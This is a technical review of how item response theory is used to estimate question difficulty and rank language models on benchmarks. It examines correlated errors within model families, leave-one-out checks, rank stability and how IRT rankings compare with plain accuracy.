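One study first analyzed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 questions from HELM, and of 451 mostly open models to 11,994 questions from MMLU-Pro. When its IRT model gave every question the same difficulty, the residual correlations between language models were strongly positive. The correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative, when difficulty could vary between questions. This could mean that the language models are nearly independent and their errors overlap only because some questions are harder for all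 of them, or that the IRT model has counted their shared errors as difficulty.

To see whether the second reading was possible, Jo and colleagues trained 57 classifiers whose relationships to one another were known. Each predicted from census-type data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which differed in the number and depth of their trees, the rule for splitting the data and the random starting point. Another 15 were neural networks, and two were logistic regressions. The researchers fitted IRT to the forests alone, then added the regressions, the neural networks and finally 25 artificial classifiers whose chance of success was the same on every item.

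When the forests were fitted alone, their residual correlations looked like noise. Correlations among the forests appeared as other classifiers were added. The same thing happened on HELM, where OpenAI's models looked independent of one another when they were the only respondents, but became visibly correlated as Jo and colleagues added models from other developers.

As a simplified example, suppose that 40 identical forests all fail item A and pass item B. An IRT model fitted only to the forests estimates that A is extremely hard and B extremely easy. Its predicted chances of passing are close to 0 for A and 1 for B, so every residual is close to zero, leaving nothing to correlate. Now add 40 unrelated classifiers of the same overall ability, half of which pass each item. The pass rates become 25% for A and 75% for B. Every forest now has a residual of about −0.25 on A and +0.25 on B, so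 the forests' residuals are positively correlated across items.

As this example suggests, many items appeared either very easy or very hard when the set contained only one family, and the estimated difficulties spread out more evenly when the models were more diverse. Refitting the same set of models would not have exposed the problem, because Jo and colleagues got practically the same parameters each time.

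The 25 artificial classifiers call for more caution than the other models. All items are equally hard for them, so including them makes the estimated difficulties more alike. If an analyst added enough of them, even unrelated classifiers that fail on the same truly hard items would seem to share errors. The neural networks and regressions are better evidence, since some people's incomes can be harder than others' for them to predict.

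### What diversity can guarantee

Jo and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. For any pattern of agreement among models, some set of hidden item properties makes the models independent once those properties are fixed. A flexible enough IRT model can therefore attribute the agreement within any family to item properties. On both leaderboards, the residual correlations shrank towards zero as the researchers increased the number of abilities per model, up to 64. An analyst who keeps adding abilities until the model fits well may end up with an ability that measures which developer trained a model.

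Their stability theorem concerns how firmly the data determine the abilities and item parameters. If a set of parameters is near the best fit, and its predicted chances of success differ from the best fit's by at most a small total amount, ε, then it lies within a constant times ε/√h of a set that reproduces the best fit's predictions exactly, where h measures how much the models and items vary in the direction in which they vary least. When h is large, parameters that predict almost the same answers must be almost the same, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling, whereas when h is small, very different difficulties and abilities may fit almost equally well.

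The theorem gives an upper limit on instability, so a small h is a warning but does not prove that the estimates are wrong. A large h also does not show that the respondents are independent, because h depends on total variation, and duplicating a model's row of predictions while holding the others fixed cannot reduce h.

To explore the hidden structure of real leaderboards, Jo and colleagues fitted IRT with two abilities per model. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely followed accuracy. This is consistent with one ability being enough, but it would also happen if the models were too alike for a second ability to be detectable. They leave the question open.

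The result was clearer for the 451 open models, which formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. The clusters matched the models' origins, including shared contributors, model families and development methods. They did not match differences in accuracy between types of question, as they should have if they reflected specialisation, for example in maths or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models do share errors, and that it would be a mistake to explain the errors away with a second ability.

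### Studies built on variants

The early study that used only random forests gave results that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues later called "very smooth and expectable". The later experiment with forests gives a reason for caution about such results, because IRT fitted to one family can count the models' shared mistakes as item difficulty. The 2016 experiment by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues was broader, but most of its 15 families still contributed several versions of one method. If the families were equal in size and had an internal correlation of 0.5, the 128 classifiers would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones.

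In 2019, Lalor and colleagues built "artificial crowds" of models to estimate item difficulties for datasets too large for people to answer in full. They trained 1,000 LSTM networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, and 1,000 more to judge whether a film review is positive. They gave each network a random part of the training data, with wrong labels on some of the examples. This produced a wide range of ability from two basic designs.

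They then fitted Rasch models to the networks' answers and to existing answers from about 1,000 people per task, and compared the two rankings of item difficulty. They repeated the comparison with a more complex type of network that has a separate memory.

| Rank correlation of item difficulties | Sentence pairs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM networks and people | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Memory networks and people | 0.50 | 0.39 |
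| One half of the people and the other half | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row rules out random variation among the people as the explanation. With crowds this large, the difficulties for people and for these networks were both estimated precisely, and they differed. For example, the sentence pair about whether a girl who is unwrapping something will find out what is under the paper ranked 55th from the easiest for people, but 172nd for the LSTMs and 176th for the memory networks. Another thousand LSTMs would have made the estimates of what is hard for LSTMs more precise, but no closer to the human order.

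In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) asked which of 29 language datasets could still separate strong models. Their 90 respondents were 18 models, each tested at five points in its training. Twelve of the models were MiniBERTas, small versions of RoBERTa trained on between one million and one billion words, and two were full-sized RoBERTas, so 70 of the 90 respondents came from closely related designs. The fifth saved version of each model was the one that did best in validation. If that was also one of the other four, two respondents would be identical.

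The researchers had good reason to include weak and half-trained models, because IRT can fit poorly when all the respondents are strong. The variants filled in the lower part of the ability scale. The researchers also checked how far their results depended on the best models. For each item, they calculated the slope of the curve at the best model's ability, as Zhou and colleagues later did to measure saturation. They then refitted the curves without the four strongest models and compared each dataset's upper-quartile slope with its original value. The two sets of values correlated at 0.955.

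That result is reassuring about the four removed models but provides little evidence about the MiniBERTas, which supplied 60 of the 90 rows in the first fit and 60 of the remaining 70 in the second. If similarities among the MiniBERTas had distorted the curves, the distortion would have been much the same in both fits. Dropping the MiniBERTas and keeping the strong models would have tested for this, but it would also have removed most of the weaker models.

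The largest set of variants is in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 6,612 checkpoints of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. The researchers aimed to predict how performance grows with training computation. They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that computation, so they can estimate the line for a new model from a small number of questions and convert it into expected scores using the item parameters.

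One method replaces right-or-wrong answers with the probability the model gave to the correct option. In a simulation, it needed as few as two respondents for a reliable calibration, while right-or-wrong answers needed 30 to 60 times as many. But each simulated probability was the value on the item's curve plus a tiny error, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so two respondents were nearly enough to determine a curve with two parameters. The simulation does not show that two related models would be enough, because two checkpoints from one training run could both lie far from the curve that fits other models, and in the same direction.

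### When variants are the right population

An item's difficulty is defined only for some population of respondents, and the variants may be the right population. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) defines difficulty relative to a chosen reference population, so difficulty for people and difficulty for AI methods are separate quantities, and choosing the respondents is part of deciding what to measure.

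In the example with 90 copies, the fitted difficulties badly mispredict the next unrelated model but are nearly right for a 91st copy. A team about to train another version of the same model can therefore use the family's recurring mistakes to help predict which items that version will fail. Lalor and colleagues similarly argue that a company may run thousands of experiments on one internal dataset and discard most of the results, although these could show which examples are hard for the kind of model it builds.

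The same reply supports *Item Response Scaling Laws*, which is meant to track models as they grow. Its users want to make predictions about checkpoints. But thousands of checkpoints from a few training runs are good evidence about those runs and much weaker evidence about a run with new data or a new architecture.

Lalor and colleagues also used difficulties estimated from LSTMs to choose training examples of middling difficulty for MT-DNN, a stronger model with a different design. With 0.1% of the training data, accuracy was 82.4%, against 81.8% for examples chosen at random. With 1%, it was 85.4% against 84.9%. With 10%, random choice did better, at 88.3% against 86.7%. The small gains at 0.1% and 1% suggest that some of what was hard for the LSTMs was relevant to MT-DNN too, although choosing middling examples may have helped for other reasons.

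A study that uses variants should therefore limit its conclusions to that family. A public leaderboard that compares models from many developers cannot do this, and its largest family has the most influence on which questions count as hard. The 2022 paper offers one safeguard by requiring at least ten systems with different architectures or technologies before estimating difficulties for a benchmark. One of its 18 benchmarks had only ten. By the design effect, ten independent systems would be as informative as 55 models in five families of 11, with a correlation of 0.45 within each family.

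### Removing near copies

The simplest remedy is to drop models whose answers are almost the same. Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that no two models' right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. The same rule would remove all but one of the 90 copies. It needs no information about who made the models, so it would also catch pairs whose similarity is unexplained, such as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3.

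The cut-off leaves in many related models that are merely similar, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that their set provides less information than 114 independent respondents would. It can also remove unrelated models, because the correlation includes everything that makes an item easy or hard for all models. If two independent models each have a 98% chance of success on half the items and a 2% chance on the other half, their results correlate at 0.92, even though one model's success on an item doesn't affect the other's chance of success. Correlating residuals avoids this mistake, but only if the set of models is diverse enough for shared errors to show up in the residuals.

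Land and Bikel's sensitivity checks varied the number of models but not the 0.8 cut-off. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 97% when they kept every second model in order of ability, and to 90% when they kept every fourth. These results show how many models their test needs after the near copies are removed, but not what effect removing them had.

A stricter approach is to keep only one model per family, which stops a large family from dominating and makes the remaining rows closer to independent. But with ten equal-sized families and a correlation of 0.5 within each, this leaves ten models, while the full set carried as much information as 18 independent models. It also requires knowing which models belong to which family, and it does not remove the errors that strong models from different companies share.

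Weighting the rows keeps more of the data than using one model per family. Dividing each model's log-likelihood by the size of its family makes the 90 copies count as one respondent and reduces the gap between the two items from 5.9 to 0.36. Vania and colleagues similarly weighted each item by the inverse of its dataset's size so that large datasets would not dominate the fit. For families of models, the case for either method rests on the arithmetic in this example.

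### Putting families into the model

A statistical model can also represent the families directly. One version adds a term u to the Rasch formula, with a separate value for each combination of family and item:

log-odds of success = θ − b + u.

If one family fails an item that other families pass, its u for that item is negative, and the general difficulty b can stay at the value estimated from the other families. The software estimates the typical size of these u terms from all the items together, much as the mixed models recommended by Keller and colleagues do for question difficulty. This requires several families, because with only one, the data depend on b and u only through their difference, and a hard item can't be distinguished from a weakness shared across the family.

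Jo and colleagues describe a version that needs no family labels. It first fits ordinary IRT, then estimates a correlation for every pair of models by matching how often both succeed on the same items. Their reported results use the simpler residual correlations instead. The two-step method can describe which models err together, but it does not correct the difficulty estimates, because the first step still treats the rows as independent. Applied to the 90 copies, its first step would still place the two items 5.9 units apart. Jo and colleagues argue that the first step remains accurate despite the correlations, but their argument relies on the number of items growing, and adding items does not give any single item more respondents.

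Resampling by family corrects the estimates' margins of error without changing the estimates themselves. The analyst draws whole families at random, with replacement, until the new set has as many families as the original, then refits the item response model. Repeating this many times produces a spread of estimates for each item's difficulty, which shows how much that difficulty depends on which families happened to be available.

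Resampling individual models almost never leaves out a whole family. With ten families of ten models, about one in 38,000 samples of 100 individual models leaves out a given family, compared with 35% of samples of ten whole families. In the simulations of *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, resampling individual models gave standard errors close to the true spread of the estimates, but that result carries over to a real response matrix only if its rows are independent.

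### Holding out whole families

Researchers can also test whether item parameters work for a model family left out of the calibration. Leaving out one model at a time is too lenient, because other models from its family remain in the calibration. With 90 copies of one model, each left-out copy would be easy to predict from the other 89, so the method would appear to work very well.

In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) grouped models into families by base architecture and training procedure, so that all Llama variants, for example, formed one family. On four tasks from HELM-Lite, with up to 95 models, they held out whole families and predicted each held-out model's full score from its answers to a few randomly chosen questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points for the plain average of those answers and for a Rasch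 model.

| Task | Average, 16 questions | Rasch, 16 questions | Average, 64 questions | Rasch, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 9.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| MATH | 7.9 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 12.8 |

On law, medicine and maths, the Rasch model's error was 16% to 21% lower than the plain average's, so it carried some useful information over to unseen families. It failed badly on translation, but that may have nothing to do with families. HELM-Lite scores translations on a continuous scale by their overlap with a reference text, which poorly suits a model of right and wrong answers.

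Helm and colleagues' own method compares the content of a model's answers with stored answers from other models, then uses regression to predict the model's score. With 16 questions, it beat the Rasch model on every task except maths. They expect it to do better in ordinary use, when the stored answers include some from the new model's relatives. Similarity within a family makes item parameters look more certain than they are, but it also makes another family member's score easier to predict.

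These experiments do not show how much accuracy the Rasch model lost when it had to predict a new family, because the table has no matching results with related models left in. Li and colleagues made that comparison for only one family, Mixtral, and the error in the percentage score was over a third higher when the family was held out than with a random split. Some of that difference may be due to the particular models tested. Repeating the comparison for each large family would show how much is due to losing the related models.

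## Are the resulting rankings stable, and do they improve on accuracy?

Most leaderboard readers want to know which model is better, so an error in estimated ability matters to them mainly if it changes the ranking. Researchers often call IRT rankings stable, but they use "stable" to describe the results of several different tests.

| What the researcher changes | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
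| The sample of items | Whether the order depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include |
| One model in the calibration set | Whether a single respondent has a large influence on the item parameters |
| A whole model family | Whether the order depends on errors that related models share |
| The IRT model, the estimation method or the judge | Whether the order depends on the analyst's choices |
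| Nothing, apart from running the models again | Whether the order depends on chance in the models' answers |

A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another. If every model always gives the same answer to the same question, repeated runs produce the same ranking, even if the questions are unrepresentative.

### A new sample of questions

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues make the best-known case for IRT rankings in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021). They studied the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a test in which systems answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They had answers from 161 systems to 11,873 public development questions, and from 115 of those systems to a hidden test set.

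They drew two non-overlapping samples of development questions, ranked the systems on each by accuracy and by ability, and measured the agreement between the two samples' rankings with Kendall's τ. The ability estimates came from an IRT model with a ceiling but no floor, and the samples ranged from 25 questions to half the set. Ability gave more consistent rankings than accuracy, and its advantage was largest in small samples. Its rankings on the development samples also agreed more closely with those on the full test set. This second advantage was statistically clearer, because the first comparison used two small samples, both noisy.

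The advantage disappeared when all the data were used. The table shows how closely rankings on the full development set and the full test set agree. The abilities here come from a 2PL model because the model with a ceiling overfitted.

| Ranking on the development set | Agreement (τ) with test accuracy | Agreement (τ) with test ability |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy | 0.953 | 0.931 |
| By ability | 0.944 | 0.950 |

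If there are no ties, the fraction of pairs that change order between two rankings is (1 − τ)/2. The 115 systems form 6,555 pairs, so about 154 pairs changed order between the two accuracy rankings and about 164 between the two ability rankings. Development accuracy predicted test accuracy slightly better than ability did, so it is the better choice for predicting which systems will be most accurate on the test set. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that IRT rankings are modestly more reliable on SQuAD, but their results support this only for samples of the questions.

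Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the questions and the models together in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They set aside five of 70 language models, calibrated items on the other 65, and then ranked those five. They repeated this on 50 random samples of 100 items from a summarisation benchmark and a translation benchmark, and compared each of the five models' ranks with its rank in a joint calibration of all 70.

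On the summarisation benchmark, the rank error for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a standard deviation of 2.7 places with IRT and 17.6 with an average score. IRT had the smaller standard deviation for all five newcomers on both benchmarks, although its largest was 10.4 places. Liao and colleagues also report average absolute deviations as small as 0.1 places. That 0.1 average has a reported standard deviation of 7, which is impossibly large for absolute deviations with so small an average, so moves up and down must have cancelled out in these averages.

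The baseline may also have been fragile. In the paper's plot of Gemini's estimated ability on the same samples, the baseline is the average log-odds of the scores, which a single score close to zero can pull down a long way. If the ranking comparison used the same baseline, an average of the raw scores might have done better.

### Removing one model

Meta researchers published a leaderboard with several more checks in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026). They wrote 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning with widely available knowledge. Nearly all of the 53 respondents are configurations of language models, each a model at a particular thinking level, which sets how much it reasons before answering. Language models grade the answers, giving partial credit, and a version of the 2PL for continuous scores is used to estimate abilities from the grades.

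Patel and colleagues removed each of their 47 reported configurations in turn, refitted the item parameters to the others, and scored the removed one with the new parameters. No configuration's estimated ability changed by more than 0.063, and the median change was 0.024. They conclude that the item parameters are reliable enough to score future models.

That conclusion does not follow for models unlike those in the set, because closely related configurations stayed in the calibration when one was removed. The published leaderboard has GPT 5.4 at four thinking levels, and GPT 5.4 Pro and GPT 5.4 Mini at three each. When a refit leaves out one of these ten, it still includes the other nine, which make similar errors.

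A calibration can look almost perfectly stable when respondents are removed one at a time and still be badly distorted, as in the earlier example with 90 copies of one model. With all the copies in the calibration set, a Rasch fit puts the two items about 5.89 units apart, although they are equally hard for the ten unrelated models. Removing one copy only reduces the gap to 5.87, while removing all 90 reduces it to zero.

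Tests that hold out whole model families have mostly measured error rather than how the models rank. Helm and colleagues measured the error in predicted scores, and Li and colleagues, who held out one family, measured the error in both scores and abilities.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* also removes one model at a time, but it checks the stability of item difficulties rather than model rankings. The researchers refitted a one-parameter IRT model 12 times on each of 21 benchmarks, leaving out a different one of their 12 language models each time, and compared the new difficulties with the original ones. The average rank correlation was at least 0.970 on every benchmark, and the lowest for any single refit was 0.909. The researchers take this as support for using 12 models.

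The correlations are less impressive than they look because each refit keeps 11 of the 12 models. A Rasch fit estimates an item's difficulty from the number of models that answer it correctly. Suppose the 12 models' results were equally variable but unrelated, so that no item was harder than another for models in general. Item totals over all 12 models would still correlate with totals over 11 of them at √(11/12), or about 0.96.

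The averages for three sets of logic puzzles, 0.970 to 0.976, are barely above that level. The other 18 benchmarks, with averages of at least 0.984, give better evidence of a shared difficulty. The 12 models include three Qwen models from Alibaba, so removing one still leaves two related models. A harder test would estimate the difficulties from two separate groups of models.

The leave-one-model-out check could hardly have tested whether the rankings were stable. An ordinary Rasch fit to complete data ranks models by accuracy, so removing one model cannot change the order of the others.

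### Repeated runs and close neighbours

Patel and colleagues ran nearly every configuration five times and estimated its ability from each run separately, with the item parameters fixed. The estimate from a single run typically differed from the average of the runs by about 0.05. One in twenty differed by more than about 0.16, and the largest difference was about 0.30.

These swings are as large as the gaps between neighbouring entries. The published leaderboard has 46 entries for language models, with a median gap of 0.045 between consecutive entries. Ten entries in the middle of the table lie between 0.09 and −0.16, so a swing of 0.30 could move the first of them below the last. The researchers consider the broad order stable even with a single run, but recommend several runs when small differences matter.

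They report 95% margins of about ±0.05 for most entries and warn against reading much into differences below about 0.1. Of the 45 gaps between neighbouring entries in the ranking, 36 are that small.

The true margins are probably wider. The researchers estimated each configuration's ability separately from the 615 public problems and the 205 private ones. If the margin for the full benchmark were ±0.05 and the two sets of problems were equally informative on average, the two estimates would typically differ by about 0.04. The median difference was 0.13, which implies a margin of roughly ±0.16 for all 820 problems.

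One likely reason is that the formula for the standard error counts each judge's score on each problem as separate evidence. Five judges scored the same answers, and their scores correlate at 0.92 on average, so the second to fifth judges add much less information than the formula assumes. Configurations may also differ in which problems suit them, and the 2PL treats those differences as independent noise on each problem.

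### Another judge or another IRT model

The same researchers calibrated the benchmark separately with each of the five judges, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.996. But Claude 4.7 Opus at its high thinking level came eighth with one judge and thirteenth with two others, and GPT 5.4 Mini at its high level ranged from 27th to 32nd. The judges differed by up to 8.2 percentage points in how generously they scored. The joint model corrects for this difference, but a single correction for generosity cannot remove disagreement over particular configurations.

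The choice of IRT model can also change the ranking. On SQuAD, Rodriguez and colleagues found a τ of 0.947 between the rankings from the 2PL and the version with a ceiling, with about 3% of pairs changing order. Between the version with a ceiling and the Rasch model, τ was 0.895 and about 5% of pairs changed order. Reporting only one of these rankings leaves out a source of uncertainty at least as large as the change from development to test questions.

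The estimation method also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that two halves of the test data gave the same order of 12 models with their standard neural method, but a version with a different network architecture put nine of the 66 pairs in a different order. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues also found fast methods unreliable for ranking small sets of models.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

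A rank correlation summarises the order of every model in the set, and most pairs of models in a varied set are easy to rank. Suppose two methods agree on every model except the best ten, which they rank in opposite orders. One method's best model is then the other's tenth. The more weak models the set contains, the less this reversal lowers the correlation.

| Models in the set | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
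|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| 20 | 0.752 | 0.526 |
| 50 | 0.984 | 0.927 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

With 100 models, the squared differences for the ten reversed ranks sum to 330, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 330 / (100 × 9,999) = 0.998. A researcher could report this as almost perfect agreement, even though the two methods disagree on the order of every pair among those ten models, which are the ones that matter to someone buying the best model.

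Ordinary noise has the same effect in a milder form. The correlation between two noisy measurements of the same abilities is approximately

(variance of the abilities) / (variance of the abilities + variance of the noise).

The swings in the GIM benchmark imply noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in a single run. The abilities of all 46 entries have a standard deviation of 0.90, so two single runs of the whole leaderboard should correlate at about 0.99. The abilities of the top eight entries have a standard deviation of only 0.16, so with the same noise, two runs of those entries should correlate at about 0.79.

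Adding old and weak models to a set helps calibration, but it also raises the rank correlation without making the order of the leading models more certain. Studies that compare rankings should therefore report the agreement among the leading models separately, or say how many pairs of models differ by more than their margins of error.

### How often the IRT order differs from accuracy

When every model answers every item and each answer is scored right or wrong, the Rasch ranking is the same as the accuracy ranking. Other versions of item response theory, such as the 2PL, can differ from the accuracy ranking only through the weights they give to items.

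Take two models that have answered the same items. Items that both solve or both miss add the same amount to the two weighted scores, so only the items on which they disagree can affect the order. Let A solve m_A items that B misses, and let B solve m_B items that A misses. If m_A is larger, A has the higher accuracy. The 2PL nevertheless puts B first if

m_B × (average discrimination of B's items) > m_A × (average discrimination of A's items).

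Suppose models A and B disagree on 200 of 1,000 items, and A answers 105 of them correctly while B answers the other 95 correctly. A is then one percentage point ahead in accuracy. B overtakes A if its 95 items are at least 10.5% more discriminating on average than A's 105. If the discriminations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference that large occurs by chance about one time in 13. If A instead answers 140 of the 200 correctly, it leads by eight points, and B's items would have to be more than twice as discriminating as A's for B to overtake it.

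Reversals should therefore occur mostly between models with nearly the same accuracy, where accuracy doesn't establish an order either. If both models were equally likely to win each of the 200 items, a split of 105 to 95 or wider would still occur about half the time. In such cases the 2PL order may be the better guess because it gives less weight to uninformative items, but the weights are estimated with error.

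In published comparisons, ranking models by IRT ability gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. On the SQuAD development set, Kendall's τ between accuracy and 2PL ability was 0.954 for 115 systems, so about 150 of the 6,555 pairs of systems (2.3%) changed order. For the GIM benchmark, the ordinary correlation between ability and the average score was 0.986, and Patel and colleagues do not expect IRT to produce a different ranking. They value it for handling missing answers and for comparing scores on different groups of problems.

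The choice of respondents and the fitting method can make the difference between IRT and accuracy rankings look larger. Rodriguez and colleagues report a τ of only 0.907 between the 2PL and Rasch rankings. In theory, the Rasch model ranks systems in the same order as accuracy, so this is also a comparison with accuracy. But the figure probably covers all 161 systems, including poor submissions that the organisers kept off the test leaderboard, and the approximate fitting method may not reproduce the accuracy order exactly.

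IRT and accuracy rankings disagree much more when the test contains many wrong labels or the responses are not simply right or wrong. In the β³-IRT experiment on digit images, which estimated ability from predicted probabilities, the rank correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.33.

### Does the IRT order predict anything else?

A ranking that differs from the accuracy ranking is an improvement only if it better matches something that matters outside the test, which could be performance on other benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues found that ability predicts this performance better than accuracy does, but mainly when tests are short. On held-out questions, the plain average slightly outperformed Ai2's BenchMIRT.

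*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses IRT to choose the questions and then scores the models with a plain average. Its researchers ranked 12 models on each of eight maths benchmarks and compared each ranking with the models' order by average score on the other seven. They then removed questions until the remaining difficulties were spread as evenly as possible, and ranked the models again.

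| Questions in the ranking | Average ρ with the other benchmarks | Average τ with the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.890 | 0.802 |
| Random selection of the same size | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| Selection with evenly spread difficulty | 0.930 | 0.848 |

The random selections show that the shorter length did not cause the improvement. But 12 models form only 66 pairs, and the rise in τ amounts to about one and a half pairs per benchmark. Minerva-Math alone accounts for 60% of the total gain in ρ. Its full version agreed poorly with the other benchmarks, at 0.601, and the selection raised this to 0.790. On three of the eight benchmarks, ρ did not change.

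Human preference is another possible standard. Liao and colleagues fitted three multiple-choice benchmarks together, with a general ability for each model and a separate adjustment for each benchmark. For 40 of the models, they compared the general ability with scores from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Ranking | ρ with human preference | τ with human preference |
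|---|---|---|
| Average on MMLU (English exam questions) | 0.809 | 0.633 |
| Average on C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 0.812 | 0.641 |
| Average on CSQA (commonsense questions) | 0.615 | 0.447 |
| General ability from all three | 0.836 | 0.651 |

Forty models form 780 pairs, so the difference in τ between general ability and the C-Eval average amounts to about four pairs. The IRT abilities also draw on answers from three benchmarks, while each average uses only one. Liao and colleagues do not report an average over all three, which would have been the natural comparison. They say only that the IRT abilities "may align more closely" with human preferences, which is the strongest claim their results support.

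Zhou and colleagues also report that rankings on items selected with PSN-IRT agree better with human preference, but they ranked only 12 models. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) cites a result on medical tests from *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which IRT rankings did better than accuracy rankings on six external benchmarks.

Human votes are also an imperfect standard for judging whether a ranking has improved, because people can prefer an answer for its style or length, which an exam isn't meant to measure. A ranking could move closer to the votes without better measuring what the exam tests, and improving that measurement could move the ranking further from the votes.

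### Rankings from incomplete data

IRT has its clearest advantage when models have answered different questions, because a plain average then favors models that got easier ones. Kang (May 2026) measures this effect in simulations of four fields. In one, eight invented security products are tested against six types of attack. The best product is tested mainly on the hard attacks, while a weak one is tested only on the three easiest. The table gives the rank correlation with the true order, averaged over 20 runs.

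| Simulated field | Share of combinations tested | Plain average | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models on the GLUE tasks | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs in hospitals | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

Kang generated all of these data from the 2PL itself, so the fitted formula was exactly right. Kang acknowledges that this design favours methods that model difficulty. The simulations show that the plain average can fail badly and that the 2PL can correct it when its assumptions hold. They provide little evidence of how well the 2PL would do with real models that have several abilities or share errors with related models.

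The conditions were also favourable because each product faced each tested type of attack 500 times, giving its success rate a standard error of at most about two percentage points, whereas a language model usually answers a benchmark question once. The result for security products was the same to three decimal places in all 20 runs, so the runs apparently did not vary which product faced which attacks. The simulation's only comparison was with the plain average, so it can't show whether separate discriminations were necessary. A Rasch model, which also adjusts for difficulty, might have corrected most of the ranking.

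Kang's larger experiment simulated ten systems and ten items under 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty range. When results were missing at random, the plain average's rank correlation never fell below 0.77. When the missing results depended on difficulty, it fell as low as 0.24, but the 2PL's correlation stayed at or above 0.993 even then.

Randomly missing answers do even less harm on a large benchmark. With only ten items of very different difficulty, three random ones can easily be much harder than another three. If two models each answer a different random 1,000 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, the random selection typically shifts a score of 70% by only about 1.4 points. The average becomes seriously misleading when someone chooses questions that favour one model, or when a model cannot answer some types of question, such as those with images.

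IRT can correct for this only if the models and items overlap enough to connect the ability scale. Kang required every system to have results on at least two items and every item to have results from at least three systems, but that rule is not enough. Suppose three models answer items 1 and 2 while three others answer items 3 and 4. Both conditions hold, but adding 1 to the abilities and difficulties in the second group changes none of the predictions. The data then cannot show which group has higher ability, and any ranking of all six models depends on the prior. A few items that every model answers would connect the two groups.

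The reason an answer is missing also matters. The 2PL can adjust for items that a model skipped because they are hard, since it estimates their difficulty from other models' answers, but not for gaps that depend on whether the answer was right. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 answers 20 items of difficulty 0 and gets ten right, but its developer publishes only the ten right answers and five of the wrong ones. A Rasch fit to these 15 answers estimates an ability of log 2, or 0.69, instead of 0. The plain average is also too high, at 67% instead of 50%.

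On the GIM benchmark, some configurations failed to return an answer on up to 13% of attempts because of timeouts, server errors or responses that ran out of space. Patel and colleagues treat these failures as missing. GPT 5.4 has an average score of 0.620 at its high thinking level and 0.616 at its highest, where it failed to answer 2.3% of the time. Its estimated ability, which leaves out the failures, is 1.21 at the high level and 1.23 at the highest, so the order reverses.

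That gap is far smaller than the margins of error, so neither order is well established. The reversal may also appear without IRT. Leaving the failures out of the average raises the highest level's score to 0.63. This is above the high level's score, unless more than about 1.7% of attempts at the high level also failed.

Whether to leave out attempts that ended without an answer depends on the cause. A server error is not evidence about a model's reasoning, but a model that reasons until it reaches its output limit may have done so because it could not solve the problem. Treating that attempt as missing gives the model credit for an answer it might never have found, even though a user would have received no answer.
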